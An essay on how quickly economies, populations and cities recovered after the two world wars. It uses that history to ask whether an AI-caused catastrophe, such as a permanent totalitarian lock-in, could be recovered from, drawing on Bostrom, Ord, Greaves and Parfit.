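# Recovery after the world wars, and whether an AI catastrophe could be recovered from

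## What makes a catastrophe recoverable?

In 1945 the centres of Berlin, Warsaw and Tokyo were in ruins. The Second World War had killed tens of millions of people and destroyed railways, factories and houses across much of Germany, Japan and the western Soviet Union. All three countries regained their prewar output within about a decade of the war's end and had exceeded it by 1960. By then, journalists were writing about economic miracles in West Germany and Japan.

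Economic historians study this recovery for its own sake. It also has a part in a newer debate, about how much harm artificial intelligence (AI) could do and whether people could repair the harm afterwards. A natural reply to warnings about AI is that humanity has been through terrible things before, two world wars among them, and came out richer. One answer accepts the history and denies that it carries over. In steps, it goes like this:

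1. The world wars were the worst disasters that the industrial age actually produced.
2. The societies that went through them recovered.
3. So the damage, enormous as it was, had a bound.
4. A failure of AI may have no bound.

If all of this is right, the recovery after 1945 is poor evidence that people could recover from an AI disaster. No author has made this whole argument. It combines claims that different people made for different purposes, and some are better supported than others.

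That the wars were the worst is fairly safe, with one awkward detail. The scientist Vaclav Smil, in *The Mega-Wars That Shaped World History*, holds that natural catastrophes and epidemics together took fewer lives than deliberate killing did. Luke Muehlhauser, who ranked history's deadliest events by share of world population for *Three wild speculations* (2017), got a slightly different answer. His worst event since industrialisation is the First World War taken together with the influenza pandemic that followed it, which between them killed 4.1% of humanity. On that count the Second World War comes below a pairing of the First with a disease. (The Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan, both long before industry, killed about 10% each.)

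Muehlhauser also comes closest to being a source for the idea of a bound on recoverable damage. He thinks none of the events on his list came close to knocking civilisation off the upward path that began with the industrial revolution, and he guesses that doing so would take the deaths of 15% of the world's people, or perhaps more. He calls this a wild speculation and says a little more study might make him abandon it. The bound also covers only deaths, so it doesn't apply to a disaster that kills few people but leaves the survivors with no say in what comes next.

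Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, told a London audience that people handle new technology badly because they experiment and make big mistakes (Taylor, 2023, *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat*). He counted European imperialism, twentieth-century communism and Nazism among the failed experiments of the industrial age, and said that it took a century or more of them "to somehow get it right". About AI he said, "Maybe we don't survive it this time." His reasons were that AI can make decisions by itself, unlike bombs or printing presses, and that it is developing too fast for people to adapt.

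Harari offers this as a conjecture, with a "maybe", and his history is imprecise. He put the death toll of the failed experiments in the billions, but 4.1% of the world's population in 1918 is fewer than 80 million people. Still, the argument needs his point that industrial societies learned from their disasters, which they could do only because each disaster left somebody able to learn.

### Four things that can recover

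A good deal hangs on the word "recovered", and people use it for at least four different things.

The simplest kind of recovery is level recovery, which means that output or population has returned to its prewar level. It is easy to measure, and most statements that a country "recovered by" some year refer to it. Trend recovery means that output or population has returned to the path it would have followed without the war. This takes longer, sometimes much longer, because the country would have kept growing in peacetime.

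A hypothetical economy illustrates the difference. It produces 100 in the last year of peace and would have kept growing by 2% a year without war. Six years of war cut its output to 50, and it then grows by 8% a year.

| Years of peace | Actual output | Output had there been no war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 113 |
| 5 | 73 | 124 |
| 9 | 100 | 135 |
| 14 | 147 | 149 |
| 15 | 159 | 152 |

To regain its prewar level, the economy has to double, which takes ln 2 / ln 1.08, or about 9 years, at 8% growth a year. Returning to its path takes longer, because by the end of the war the path has risen to about 112.6, which is 2.25 times actual output. The path also keeps rising by 2% a year, so output rises relative to it by only about 5.9% a year (1.08/1.02). Catching up therefore takes ln 2.25 / ln 1.059, or a little over 14 years.

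In the ninth year of peace, a finance minister could correctly announce that the country had recovered, even though it was producing about a quarter less than it would have without the war. If growth dropped back to 2% that year, output would keep rising but stay about a quarter below its no-war path forever, which is level recovery without trend recovery. Even if the country kept catching up, the output permanently lost between the peace and the fourteenth year would add up to more than five years of prewar production.

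A town can regain its prewar population without any of its prewar inhabitants. Newcomers who move into their houses do not bring back the dead or restore a community whose members died or scattered. For particular people and communities, it often makes no sense to ask how fast recovery came, because nothing was left to recover.

The last thing is whether the survivors can still choose their future by changing their government, laws and plans. Output can recover decades before this power does. Poland and Czechoslovakia passed their prewar output fairly early in the postwar period, but their citizens could not vote a government out of office until around 1990. Their growth figures for the 1950s would have looked the same if those regimes had been permanent.

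This kind of permanence is usually called lock-in, a state of affairs, such as a regime or a distribution of power, that nobody can any longer change from within. AI is relevant partly because it could cause lock-in. According to Philosophy Now's review *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari accepts in the book that Nazism and Stalinism ultimately failed, but fears that a totalitarian regime built with AI could prevent anyone from exposing what it was doing. Another concern is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control.

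A catastrophe is recoverable if the affected society can regain its former condition and its power to choose its future. It is irrecoverable if the society cannot do so, whatever the survivors do. An existential catastrophe is one that is irrecoverable for humanity as a whole, through either extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Whether a catastrophe is recoverable can depend on which society is being considered, since a country may recover from a war even if one of its peoples does not.

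### Endurable and terminal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this last point a tidy form in a paper that did much to start the study of existential risk. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope, meaning the size of the group in danger, and by intensity, meaning how badly each member of the group would suffer. (Probability was a further dimension, which he left off the diagram.) With his own examples the grid looks like this:

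| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A thief steals your car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An endurable disaster may destroy a great deal, but its victims can recover or find some way to cope. A terminal disaster either kills them or cripples them for good, so that they can no longer live anything like the life they aspire to. Bostrom counts life imprisonment as terminal for a person and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people. In both cases the victims survive but lose the power to choose.

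He classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, along with a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade. Both would be "extremely horrible events", he wrote, but humanity could eventually recover from them. He added that they could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups. A single war can therefore belong in two cells of the grid, as endurable for the species and terminal for a people, so any description of the world wars as recoverable should specify who could recover.

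Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom lists disasters that have shaped people's attitudes to risk, including both world wars, the Black Death, smallpox and AIDS. He says that from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they did not much change the total of human happiness or suffering or determine the fate of the species. Both the remark and his grid have drawn criticism. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to a scheme that by definition treats genocide as a local matter. Bostrom also argues, much like Harari, that people learned to manage wars, epidemics and earthquakes through repeated trial and error, but have had no such practice with existential risks.

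The case of the Reich seems too easy, though, because Bostrom stipulates that it lasts for a decade, while someone living in occupied Europe in 1941 did not know when the occupation would end. He similarly treats a worldwide dark age as endurable so long as it is transitory. Once the description includes an end date, "endurable" follows almost automatically.

### Catastrophes without an end date

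If the Reich had never ended, it might have been an existential catastrophe. The abstract of *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes existential catastrophes as "those from which we could never come back". The book divides them by the outcome they lock in, which may be a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world in which civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form" (unrecoverable dystopia). In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord illustrated unrecoverable collapse with a disaster that destroys civilisation and ruins the environment, so that people can never undo the damage.

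Dystopia is a difficult case for measuring recovery by output. If civilisation were intact, output might show full level recovery, and even trend recovery, every year for the rest of history, even if the dystopia never ended.

People living through an existential catastrophe might not know that it was one. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers a global totalitarian takeover, aided by AI, that looks very likely to be permanent. If an existential catastrophe is defined as an event that actually destroys most of the value of humanity's future, an observer shortly after the takeover could not be certain that one had occurred, because there would still be some chance, however small, that the regime would fall.

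Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Greaves asks what "potential" could mean, and tests the answers on an example she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A dictatorship takes over the world with technology that will very probably keep it in power until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, the takeover has destroyed no potential, because the rebels could still win. Strictly speaking, hardly anything ever becomes impossible. Greaves points out that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity atom by atom. Potential might instead mean the value humanity could expect if it acted as well as possible from now on, but people fear lock-in because they do not expect humanity to act that well.

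Greaves settles on expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. If a free future is worth 100 and a future under the dictatorship is worth nothing, the best possible future is still worth 100 after the takeover, but the expected value falls to 1 because the chance of escape is only 1%. For Greaves, this fall is enough to make the takeover an existential catastrophe. If the escape then succeeds, she would describe the episode as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an equally enormous piece of good fortune.

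This seems right, and it affects how to read the definition of an irrecoverable catastrophe as one from which recovery is "impossible, whatever the survivors do." People might be able to conclude that in hindsight, but at the time they can only judge how likely recovery is. Historians can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a society's chances were good because it recovered.

A recoverable catastrophe can also be extremely bad. In another of Greaves's examples, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in unrelieved torture and leave no descendants. The sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. With enough victims, this could be as bad as human extinction. Greaves calls the case unrealistic and suggests that a definition might exclude it by requiring permanence. By the definitions given above, it would be a recoverable catastrophe.

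Writers who give permanence great weight usually draw on a page near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit says most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater. His reason was that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were a single day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. Only the war that kills everyone would prevent the rest of that history from happening.

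He expected two groups who otherwise agree on little to support his view. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people could have had. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would regret losing the sciences, the arts and the progress towards a just world that later centuries could have brought.

Not everyone accepts Parfit's ranking. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) replies to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who shares the sense that human extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. Roberts finds it troubling that, if so, extinction would presumably also make things worse in many cases where survival means a much worse life for a large number of people. Greaves lists further grounds for doubt: theories on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, theories that give priority to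 reducing suffering, and the harm that humans do to other species. But she notes that even people unmoved by extinction are likely to count a permanent totalitarian takeover among the gravest catastrophes. The distinction between recoverable and irrecoverable disasters therefore does not depend on Parfit's ranking.

Parfit's ranking assumes, however, that the survivors of a war that kills 99% of people, or their descendants, would eventually rebuild. In 1984, such a war would have left nearly 50 million people alive. If they and their descendants never rebuilt, the war would be what Ord calls an unrecoverable collapse, and most of the billion years would be lost whether it killed 99% of people or everyone. The worst events in Muehlhauser's catalogue killed about 10% of the world's people, so no recovery by humanity as a whole, including the one after 1945, tests Parfit's assumption.

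## How quickly did output return after 1945?

Individual countries did recover after 1945. Economic historians usually date their recovery by GDP per head, which is a country's yearly output, adjusted for prices, divided by its population. Many of the dates come from the work of Angus Maddison, a British economist who turned scattered national estimates into comparable yearly series. In his 1990-dollar figures, the Soviet Union passed its prewar level in 1948, Germany in 1954 and Japan in 1956.

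| Country | Prewar year | Lowest GDP per head on record | GDP per head passed prewar level | Total GDP passed prewar level | Yearly growth per head from the low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1938 | 1946, about 90% of prewar | 1948 | 1948 | about 12% |
| Germany | 1938 | 1946, about 45% of prewar | 1954 | 1954 | about 11% |
| Japan | 1940 | 1945, 47% of prewar | 1956 | 1953 | about 7% |

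These are all dates of level recovery, not trend recovery.

Soviet output seems to have fallen least and recovered soonest, but Maddison has no Soviet figures for the war years, so the lowest point may have been earlier and deeper. Mark Harrison (2010), in *The Soviet Union after 1945*, filled part of the gap by assuming that output per head in 1945 was about the same as in 1946, when the harvest failed and factories were still converting to peacetime work. On that assumption, growth averaged 8% a year from 1945 to 1948, with none in the first year and about 12% in each of the next two.

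Harrison compared the Soviet recovery with ten others in Europe to see whether it was unusual. He took 1938 as the prewar year for every country, and measured the depth of each country's fall by how many years before 1945 it had last been poorer.

| Country | Last prewar year poorer than 1945 | GDP per head passed 1938 level | Yearly growth from 1945 until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1928 | 1946 | 14% |
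| Norway | 1935 | 1946 | 9% |
| Finland | 1937 | 1946 | 7% |
| Netherlands | 1869 | 1948 | 27% |
| Soviet Union | 1935 | 1948 | 8% |
| Belgium | 1921 | 1948 | 5% |
| France | 1895 | 1949 | 18% |
| Austria | about 1860 | 1950 | 17% |
| Italy | 1904 | 1950 | 13% |
| Germany | 1936 | 1954 | 2% |
| Greece | about 1870 | 1956 | 10% |

Nine of the eleven countries returned to their prewar level within five years. The Dutch roughly doubled their output per head in three years. In another six countries (Britain, and neutral Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), average incomes never fell below the prewar level during the war. By comparison, the Soviet recovery looks quick but ordinary, as Harrison concludes.

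He points out that his measure of depth is flawed because it depends on how fast a country was growing before the war. The same large percentage loss of output can set an economy back only a few years if it grew quickly in the 1930s, but decades if it was stagnant. So the table does not show that the Netherlands lost many times as much as the Soviet Union.

Germany's figure of 2% a year, the lowest in the table, understates the speed of its recovery because it counts from 1945. Germany surrendered in May of that year, so output for 1945 includes four months in which its factories were still making weapons. Output per head for the whole year was still above that of 1936. In 1946 it fell to about half its 1945 level in Maddison's series. Counting from 1946, Germany took eight years to pass its 1938 level, growing by about 11% a year.

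Any figure for German output in 1946 is shaky, but later growth rates can be used to check whether output fell after the surrender. West German output grew by nearly 8% a year in the 1950s, or about 7% per head. Four years of 7% growth, from 1950 to 1954, would raise output per head by 31%, but Harrison's 2% a year would raise it by only about 20% over the whole nine years from 1945. If both rates are roughly right, Germans produced less per head in 1950 than in 1945, so output must have fallen a long way after the surrender. This would be true even if East Germany had not grown at all. Germany's average growth was therefore low mainly because its recovery started late.

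Japan's GDP per head was at its lowest in 1945, the year the country surrendered. *Lessons from the Japanese Miracle* (2015) puts it at $1,346 in 1990 dollars, which was 47% of the 1940 figure and 11% of the American one. The war had wiped out almost all of Japan's gains since the end of the nineteenth century. Growth then averaged 7.1% a year until 1956, when GDP per head passed its 1940 level. That year the government announced in its White Paper on the Economy that the recovery was over, and warned that further growth would have to come from modernisation.

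### Why sources disagree about the dates

Other sources give different years for these recoveries. Most of the economies shattered by the war regained their prewar output within five years, according to a VoxEU commentary (2019), but by Maddison's figures neither Germany nor Japan did. Such differences usually arise because people compare different things, and only sometimes because the underlying data differ.

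Japan's recovery can be dated to almost any year between 1950 and 1956, depending on the measure. *Japan's Postwar Economy* uses the average of 1934–36 as its prewar level. Total real income was below 60% of that level in 1946, roughly regained it by 1950 and was 50% above it by 1956. Income per head recovered more slowly and was only 16% above the prewar level at the end of 1956. Since it had risen by 46% from 1950 to 1956, it must have been at about 79% of the prewar level in 1950 (116/146). At a steady growth rate of about 6.5% a year, it would have passed the prewar level around 1954.

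Japan's total income regained its mid-1930s level in 1950, and its income per head did so in about 1954. Total GDP regained its 1940 level in 1953, and GDP per head in 1956. The 1940 level was harder to regain because the economy had grown in the late 1930s, and the measures per head lagged because the population grew too. Dividing 150 by 116 gives a population about 29% larger in 1956 than in the mid-1930s.

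The Soviet population, by contrast, was smaller after the war than before, which helped output per head to recover, since fewer people shared the output. In 1948 total Soviet output was only about 4% above its 1938 level, while output per head was 12% above. The figure per head therefore overstates how well the Soviet Union had recovered, because part of the increase came from people having died. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, make a similar point about the good Soviet harvest of 1937. Millions of people had starved a few years earlier, and their absence presumably raised the average consumption of the survivors.

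Borders matter most for Germany. In 1945 it lost its eastern provinces, where about 9 million people had lived in 1939, and by 1949 the rest had become two states. Maddison generally applied a country's present borders to the whole period. Broadberry and Klein use the borders of the time, so a country's total output can drop when it loses a province, even if every factory there keeps working. Maddison's figures for Germany avoid this problem, but after the war they combine West Germany, which grew very fast, with East Germany, which fell behind. Writers on the economic miracle often mean West Germany alone, and a series for it can show a recovery before 1954.

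The choice between editions of Maddison's data probably matters less. The latest, *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and Van Zanden, 2023), covers 169 countries up to 2022. It gives output in 2011 prices where Maddison used 1990 dollars, which can change how rich one country looks beside another. But according to the notes to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, the database is designed to keep each country's growth as close as possible to the growth in its national accounts. A recovery date compares a country only with its own past, so a change in the price base should hardly move it.

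Output estimates for 1945 and 1946 are weak in any edition of the data. Governments had collapsed or were converting factories to peacetime production, and four occupying powers were running separate zones in Germany. A bad estimate for one of these years distorts the depth of the fall and the growth rate measured from that year, but not the recovery date, which depends only on prewar output and the first year that exceeded it. This is a reason to trust the dates in the first table more than the growth rates beside them.

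Soviet output figures are also difficult to interpret because they depend on which year's prices statisticians use to add different goods together. Soviet officials used 1926/27 prices. *Soviet National Income and the Burden of Defence, 1937 and 1940-1944* (Harrison, 1989) found that this made munitions output look too high in 1940 and its later growth too low. The paper compared three estimates of wartime national income. The official Soviet series fell by a third between 1940 and 1942 and recovered to 88% of the 1940 level in 1944. The American economist Raymond Powell had estimated a fall of 43%, with output still a fifth below the 1940 level in 1944. Harrison's own revision was close to the official series from 1942 on, but he considered this a coincidence and not a reason to trust either series more.

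Soviet prices changed so much during the war that the choice of which year's prices to use could produce absurd results. By 1943 food in the unofficial farm markets cost 12 or 13 times as much as in 1940, while munitions had become cheaper. At 1937 prices, the Soviet Union spent more than 90% of its national income on the war in 1944. At 1944 prices, it spent under 30%. Harrison regarded both figures as meaningless. The first would have left almost nothing for civilians to live on, and the second valued food at inflated prices that did not reflect the cost of producing it.

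In a rough test, a different choice of prices does not move the Soviet recovery date from 1948. Harrison's later paper used two Soviet series for the postwar years, one at 1937 prices and one at 1982 prices. Where they overlapped, the growth rate was about a quarter lower at 1982 prices. If the same discount applied to 1946–48, growth of 12% a year would become 9%. Two years at 9% would still take output per head from about 90% of its prewar level to about 106%. The test is rough because the discount comes from a later period.

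The last complication is that GDP includes armaments. The economist Robert Higgs has argued that it should not, because defence is a cost of keeping a society going and adds nothing to what people can consume. Markevich and Harrison accept part of this but keep defence in their main figures. They reply that GDP also measures what an economy can produce, and that a country that can make shells could make something else in peacetime. They also give a second series without military services for comparison.

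German output returned to its 1938 level in 1954, and 1938 is a fair benchmark for what the economy could produce. But a good part of the 1938 output was rearmament, and West Germany still had no army in 1954, so the goods available to civilians probably regained their 1938 level somewhat sooner. In the Soviet Union, civilian goods recovered later than total output, because the state carried a heavier military burden after 1945 than before the war.

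Counting arms as output also hides the damage while a war is going on. In Harrison's series, Soviet output per worker fell when the economy converted from peace to war and fell by more when it converted back, but the war itself was not a setback.

### The slower recovery after the First World War

The speed of the recovery after 1945 surprised people partly because they remembered the previous one. Russia had the worst of it. Between 1914 and 1921 it went through a world war, a revolution and a civil war, and until recently nobody had a consistent set of yearly output figures for the period. Markevich and Harrison reconstructed them from production records for nine farm products, sixty industrial products and several other kinds of activity, all valued at 1913 prices. They used the borders that the Soviet Union had between the wars. (The new state kept 97% of the old empire's land, but by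 1922 a fifth of the people had left Moscow's control, so a comparison with the whole empire would have exaggerated the fall in total output.)

| Year | National income, 1913 = 100 | National income per head, 1913 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 82 | 77 |
| 1918 | 50 | 47 |
| 1921 | 38 | 37 |
| 1923/24 | 66 | 63 |
| 1925/26 | 96 | 89 |
| 1926/27 | 102 | 92 |
| 1927/28 | 110 | 97 |

Up to 1917, Russia's economy had done no worse than those of the other continental powers, whose GDP had fallen by an average of 23%. Most of Russia's collapse came in the next two years, when output per head halved. It then stayed around 40% of the 1913 level, and recovery began only in 1922, after the government had restored private trade. Total income passed its prewar level in 1926/27, but the population had grown despite the deaths, and a year later income per head was still 3% below its prewar level. Income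 per head did not clearly exceed the 1913 figure until 1934.

This is longer than the seven to ten years of peace that Harrison estimated for the same recovery in his paper on the Soviet Union after 1945. His shorter estimate is possible if income per head counts as recovered once it came within a few points of its 1913 level. By either estimate, this recovery took much longer than the three years needed after 1945.

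The reconstruction is quite reliable for the end of the period. The economist Paul Gregory had earlier used spending to estimate that national income in 1928 was at most 6.5% above its 1913 level. Markevich and Harrison, working from production, put it just under 10% above. The two independent estimates therefore differ by only a few percentage points, and in both, income per head was still below its prewar level. The figures for the civil war years are much less certain, especially for 1918, and those for farm output are a problem throughout. Officials under the tsar had undercounted harvests, and in the 1920s the size of the correction became a political question over which specialists risked their freedom.

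Returning to the prewar trend took longer still. Russian income per head had been growing by 1.74% a year before 1913. At that rate it would have been about 30% higher in 1928, so actual income was about a quarter below trend. Markevich and Harrison estimate that it took until 1937 for the Soviet economy to just about return to its old path, four years before Germany invaded. The prewar level that the Soviet Union regained in 1948 was therefore the result of a very late recovery and not a particularly demanding standard.

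Further west, the first war did less damage to output, but recovery was not much quicker. In Maddison's series, France's total output returned to its 1913 level in 1923 and Germany's in 1927, after a hyperinflation and the occupation of the Ruhr. France needed about five years of peace to recover after the first war and four after the second. Germany needed about nine both times, because its output fell much further in the second war but then grew faster.

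### Food and housing

Even where GDP had recovered, people were not necessarily living as they had before the war. In the Soviet Union, a famine in 1946–47 killed about 1.5 million people, according to Harrison, a year or so before output per head passed its prewar level. The state had by then been holding down consumption for a decade. According to Markevich and Harrison, total national income fell by 21% between 1937 and 1942, while personal consumption per head fell by 44% between 1937 and its wartime low, because rearmament and then the war took so much of the country's output. After 1945 the state still put a larger share of output into defence and investment than Western governments did, leaving less for households at any given level of GDP. Even so, Harrison thinks Soviet consumers made gains comparable with those of Western Europeans over the 1950s and 1960s, though from a lower starting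 point.

Japanese farming shows how total output could recover without people being better fed. According to *Japan's Postwar Economy*, every branch of agriculture, forestry and fishing except silk had passed its prewar level by 1950, and by 1956 these branches were producing 30% more than before the war. But the population had grown by about 29% since the mid-1930s, so output per person was about the same as twenty years earlier, even though total national income had grown by half. People could still have eaten better if Japan imported more food.

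The loss of housing barely lowers GDP, which measures what a country produces in a year. A house that is already standing adds only its actual or estimated rent, so GDP falls by just that amount when bombs destroy it, though the owner has lost the whole building. The work of replacing it then counts as new output, even though the family only regains what it had before. This is how the Soviet Union could lose a third of its national wealth, by Harrison's estimate, and still produce more per head three years after the war than in 1938.

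In Germany the air war had destroyed much of the housing in the cities. Millions of people were stuck in the countryside, where there was little work, while urban industry was short of workers, according to VoxEU. Price controls began to ease only with the currency reform of 1948. In June 1947 the American military government forecast that repairing the damaged homes in the areas it controlled would take about thirty years, but German GDP per head passed its 1938 level after seven years.

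## Did populations recover, and which losses were permanent?

Soviet output per head passed its prewar level in 1948, but the population did not return to its prewar size until about 1955. Germany and Japan, by contrast, had regained their prewar populations by 1946, when their output per head was still only about half its prewar level.

| Country | Before the war | Around its end | Prewar figure regained |
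|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (postwar borders) | 196.7 million, mid-1941 | 170.5 million, end of 1945 | about 1955 |
| Germany (postwar borders) | about 60 million, 1939 | about 65 million, 1946 | by 1946 |
| Japan | about 73 million, 1940 | about 72 million, November 1945 | 1946 |

Germany seems to have come out of the war with more people than it had at the start, although about 5 million of its soldiers had died. The increase came from migration. According to VoxEU, about 15 million Germans lost their homes in the lands east of the Oder and Neisse rivers, and about 13 million of them ended up in Austria or what was left of Germany. The territory of West Germany had about 43 million inhabitants in 1939 and 51 million in 1950, including about 8 million expellees. Without them, its population in 1950 would have been no larger than before the war.

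Japan's population also recovered partly through migration. The November 1945 count left out Okinawa and the millions of soldiers and settlers still overseas. More than 6 million Japanese came home over the next few years from Manchuria, Korea, Taiwan and elsewhere, while over a million people left, most of them Koreans. By 1950 Japan had about 83 million people. Net migration accounts for roughly 5 million of the 11 million added since 1945, and the rest came from a baby boom and falling death rates.

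The main complication for the Soviet Union is that its territory grew. Harrison (2017), in *Counting the Soviet Union's War Dead*, puts the true population in January 1939 at 168.5 million, about 2 million below the official census figure. Over the next seven years the country annexed eastern Poland, the Baltic states, part of Romania and some smaller areas, adding 20.3 million people. Natural increase added another 7.9 million before the German invasion. At the end of 1945, 170.5 million people were living inside the new borders, almost exactly the official 1939 figure for the old ones. Comparing those two totals would therefore suggest that the war caused no population loss.

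The recovery date of 1955 is approximate because the Soviet Union held no census between 1939 and 1959. The CIA's *Soviet Manpower and Physical Production, 1950-1960* puts the population at 196.6 million at the start of 1955 and 200.2 million a year later, so it passes the prewar level during 1955. Iosif Dyadkin, a Soviet geophysicist, gives 178.5 million for the start of 1950, and steady growth from there to the 208.8 million of the 1959 census would also pass the prewar level in 1955.

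This was only a level recovery. Before the invasion the population had been growing by about 1.6% a year, and at that rate it would have reached about 212 million by the end of 1945. The actual figure was about 41 million lower. Deaths caused by the war account for up to 27 million of the gap, and most of the other 14 million or so are children who were never born. The same growth would have brought the population to about 245 million by 1955, when it had just regained its prewar level but was still a fifth below trend. This calculation probably overstates the shortfall, since Soviet birth rates might well have fallen without the war.

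### Counting the Soviet dead

Soviet leaders gave three different figures for the country's war dead. Stalin announced 7 million, which Harrison notes was conveniently just below German losses. Khrushchev raised it to 20 million. Gorbachev put it at nearly 27 million in a speech on 8 May 1990, according to Meduza's *27 million lives lost* (2025). Only Gorbachev's figure came from a proper audit, by the demographers Andreev, Darskii and Khar'kova.

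Most of the deaths went unrecorded, so the demographers estimated them from the size of the population before and after the war. They counted everyone missing at the end of 1945 and subtracted those who would have died anyway at 1940 death rates. They did the same for children born during the war.

| Millions of people | Born before the war | Born during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Alive in mid-1941, or born later | 196.7 | 16.4 |
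| Still alive at the end of 1945 | 159.5 | 11.0 |
| Deaths | 37.2 | 5.4 |
| Deaths expected in peacetime | 11.9 | 4.1 |
| Excess deaths | 25.3 | 1.3 |

The total is 26.6 million, or about one in eight of the prewar population. It includes people who died of hunger, disease and exhaustion as well as those killed by weapons.

Other historians prefer about 25 million, largely because of emigrants. Some 2.7 million people left the Soviet Union during the war and did not return, and Harrison (2003), in *Counting Soviet Deaths in the Great Patriotic War*, thought it likely that the demographers had mistaken them for dead. Subtracting them leaves 23.9 million.

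The historian Michael Haynes pointed out that that figure is a minimum. If a German sniper killed a man in 1941 who would otherwise have died under a Leningrad tram in 1943, the war killed him, but the method counts his death among those expected in peacetime. Haynes concluded that the true toll could be anywhere up to 42.7 million, the number of deaths from all causes.

Harrison showed that the error must be far smaller. Let *d* be a person's risk of dying from ordinary causes over the period, and *k* the risk of dying from the war. The chance of surviving both is (1 − *d*)(1 − *k*), so the total risk of death is *m* = *d* + *k* − *dk*. The usual method subtracts *d* from *m*, which leaves *k* − *dk*, slightly less than the true war risk, *k* = (*m* − *d*)/(1 − *d*). Among people alive in 1941, *m* was 17.8% and *d* was 6.1%, so *k* was about 12.4%. For 194 million people, that means 24.1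 million war deaths instead of 22.6 million. A similar correction for wartime babies raises the maximum to 25.8 million. Harrison suggested a round number of 25 million, plus or minus a million.

In his 2017 paper, however, he went back to 26–27 million and did not deduct the emigrants. He mentions a suggestion that the demographers had already allowed for them by putting the population of the annexed territories at 20.3 million instead of the official 23 million. If so, deducting them again would be a mistake. The difference between 25 and 27 million therefore depends mainly on how one counts emigrants, and is unlikely to be resolved without better records of what the demographers did.

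The same paper rejects a newer claim of 42 million dead, by the Russian researcher Igor' Ivlev. For the death toll to be higher, more people must have been alive before the war or fewer must have survived it. Ivlev added 8.3 million people to the 1941 population, mostly by counting the armed forces twice.

Barber and Harrison (2006) report in *Patriotic War, 1941 to 1945* that army records show 8.7 million Soviet military deaths. They regard this as a lower limit because it leaves out at least half a million men who went missing during mobilisation. Even with these men included, most of the Soviet dead were civilians. The United States lost about 400,000 people in the war and Britain about 350,000.

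### The shortage of men

The war killed young men at a much higher rate than anyone else, and this affected family life long afterward. Brainerd (2007), in *Uncounted Costs of World War II*, found that the Soviet Union had 96 men per 100 women in their twenties in 1941, but only 70 in 1946. Because war deaths varied by region and age group, she could study how a scarcity of men affects women by comparing women in the Russian and Baltic republics who faced a severe shortage with women who faced a milder one.

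Where men were scarcer, women were less likely to marry and had fewer children. A larger share of births were outside marriage, and abortions and deaths from abortion were more common. In a later version of the work, *The Lasting Effect of Sex Ratio Imbalance on Marriage and Family* (2017), Brainerd also found that wives had less bargaining power in the groups the war had hit hardest. The effects lasted for years, and Soviet policy probably made them worse by encouraging births outside marriage and discouraging divorce.

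There is some evidence that the shortage affected the next generation. The sons of women who had faced a smaller shortage grew taller, a common sign of better health and nutrition in childhood. Brainerd treats this result as only suggestive.

None of this is visible in the national population figures after 1955. A woman who was 22 in 1945 was 32 when the Soviet population regained its prewar level. If she had never married because the men her age were dead, the recovery came too late to make much difference to her.

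### Bombed cities

Bombing destroyed some cities and left others nearby almost untouched, so economists can compare them to see whether the damage lasted. The best-known study, *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002), follows 303 Japanese cities from before the war to the 1960s. It tests whether cities that shrank relative to others because of the bombing stayed small or caught up.

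They first used deaths and destroyed buildings per inhabitant to estimate how much of each city's population change between 1940 and 1947 was due to bombing. They then tested whether the change due to bombing predicted the city's growth from 1947 to 1960. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the bombing had no effect on later growth, so the loss was permanent, while −1 would mean that cities regained everything they had lost. The result was −1.05, with a standard error of about 0.10.

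The Americans might have bombed cities that were already growing quickly and would have grown quickly after the war too. When Davis and Weinstein adjusted for each city's growth between 1925 and 1940, the coefficient shrank to −0.76, so about a quarter of the lost growth was still missing in 1960. By 1965 it was −1.03. With or without this adjustment, the typical city had returned to its old relative size within 20 years.

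Government reconstruction spending contributed little to the population recovery of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It added less than one percentage point to their growth between 1947 and 1960, when they grew by 55% to 96%. Much of the spending went to rural areas and to small northern cities that American bombers had never attacked.

A simpler explanation is that people went home. In cities where bombing killed anyone, it killed about 1% of the inhabitants on average. Most of the population loss came from people leaving because their houses had burned down, and they may have returned out of attachment to the place. Returning residents can't fully explain the recovery of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the death rates were far higher. By Davis and Weinstein's figures, which they consider too low, the atomic bombs immediately killed 20.8% of Hiroshima's people and 8.5% of Nagasaki's.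 Many Japanese also feared radiation and discriminated against survivors. Both cities still returned to their prewar growth trends, though Hiroshima took somewhat longer than most cities.

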